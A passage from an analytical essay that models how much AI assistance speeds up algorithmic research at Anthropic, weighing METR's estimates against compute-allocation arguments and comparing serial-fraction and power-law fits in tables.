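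Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to deserve 80 percent of the credit, the company would have had to make less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading lab gave so little attention to its compute. Alternatively, labor might matter far more than the model assumes, with exponents nearer 0.9 for labor and 0.1 for compute. Tadepalli replies that, by Epoch AI's estimates, companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, which would be odd if labor contributed nine times as much.

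Whether to credit AI with the acceleration from added chips depends on the question. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI caused that part of the acceleration too, and METR's 80 percent could be a fair answer to the question of what would have happened without AI. Tadepalli's division is more useful for estimating a serial fraction, because it separates the effect of faster researchers from the effect of more chips.

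Greenblatt's exponents also give a different uplift from Cotra's, especially if research compute has grown as Tadepalli supposes. The next table omits Cotra's last step, which adjusts for ideas getting harder to find.

| Model | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of labor, research compute on its old trend | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labor exponent of 0.55, research compute on its old trend | 5.3 | 7.4 |
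| Labor exponent of 0.55, research compute raised by the same factor as labor | 2.5 | 3 |

If Tadepalli is right about the chips, an uplift of 3 would have been enough. An uplift of 12 with 12 times the research compute would have made algorithms improve 12 times as fast, and METR has published no evidence of that. So either the staff's estimate is much too high, or Anthropic increased its research compute by much less than is optimal in the model, or ideas have rapidly become harder to find.

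Suppose instead that the uplift really was 12 but only 44 percent of the extra pace came from labor. Faster researchers alone would then have produced a speedup of 1.44. With research compute on its old trend, the serial fraction for labor would be 67 percent and the maximum speedup 1.5. Part of the apparent success in speeding up the chain would have come from buying more chips.

### Telling a ceiling from a power law

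As AI's help grows, the two curves that fit Anthropic's numbers separate, but slowly.

| Labor uplift | Speedup with a serial fraction of 45% | Speedup with an exponent of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 48 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Another assessment like METR's would be too imprecise to distinguish 2.1 from 2.4, since its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The gap would be large enough to detect once the uplift had quadrupled to 48, but researchers would also need to measure the uplift, and surveys are a poor way to do that. Timing matched research tasks with and without AI would be better, provided the tasks included the decisions and reviews that staff may leave out when they estimate their own gains.

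A pace well above 2.2 would refute a fixed ceiling at that level. It would not establish a power law, because the serial share might have fallen as AI learned to do more of the work. A pace that stayed near 2 while the uplift quadrupled would be evidence for a ceiling, though ideas getting harder to find could have the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, a laboratory could have AI agents that don't know the answer repeat its past research, with the same goal but at several thinking speeds. The ideas would then be equally hard to find each time.

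If the time to reach the goal stopped falling, repeating the trial with more chips would help show whether the agents had been short of compute or had been waiting for results that would take as long on any budget.
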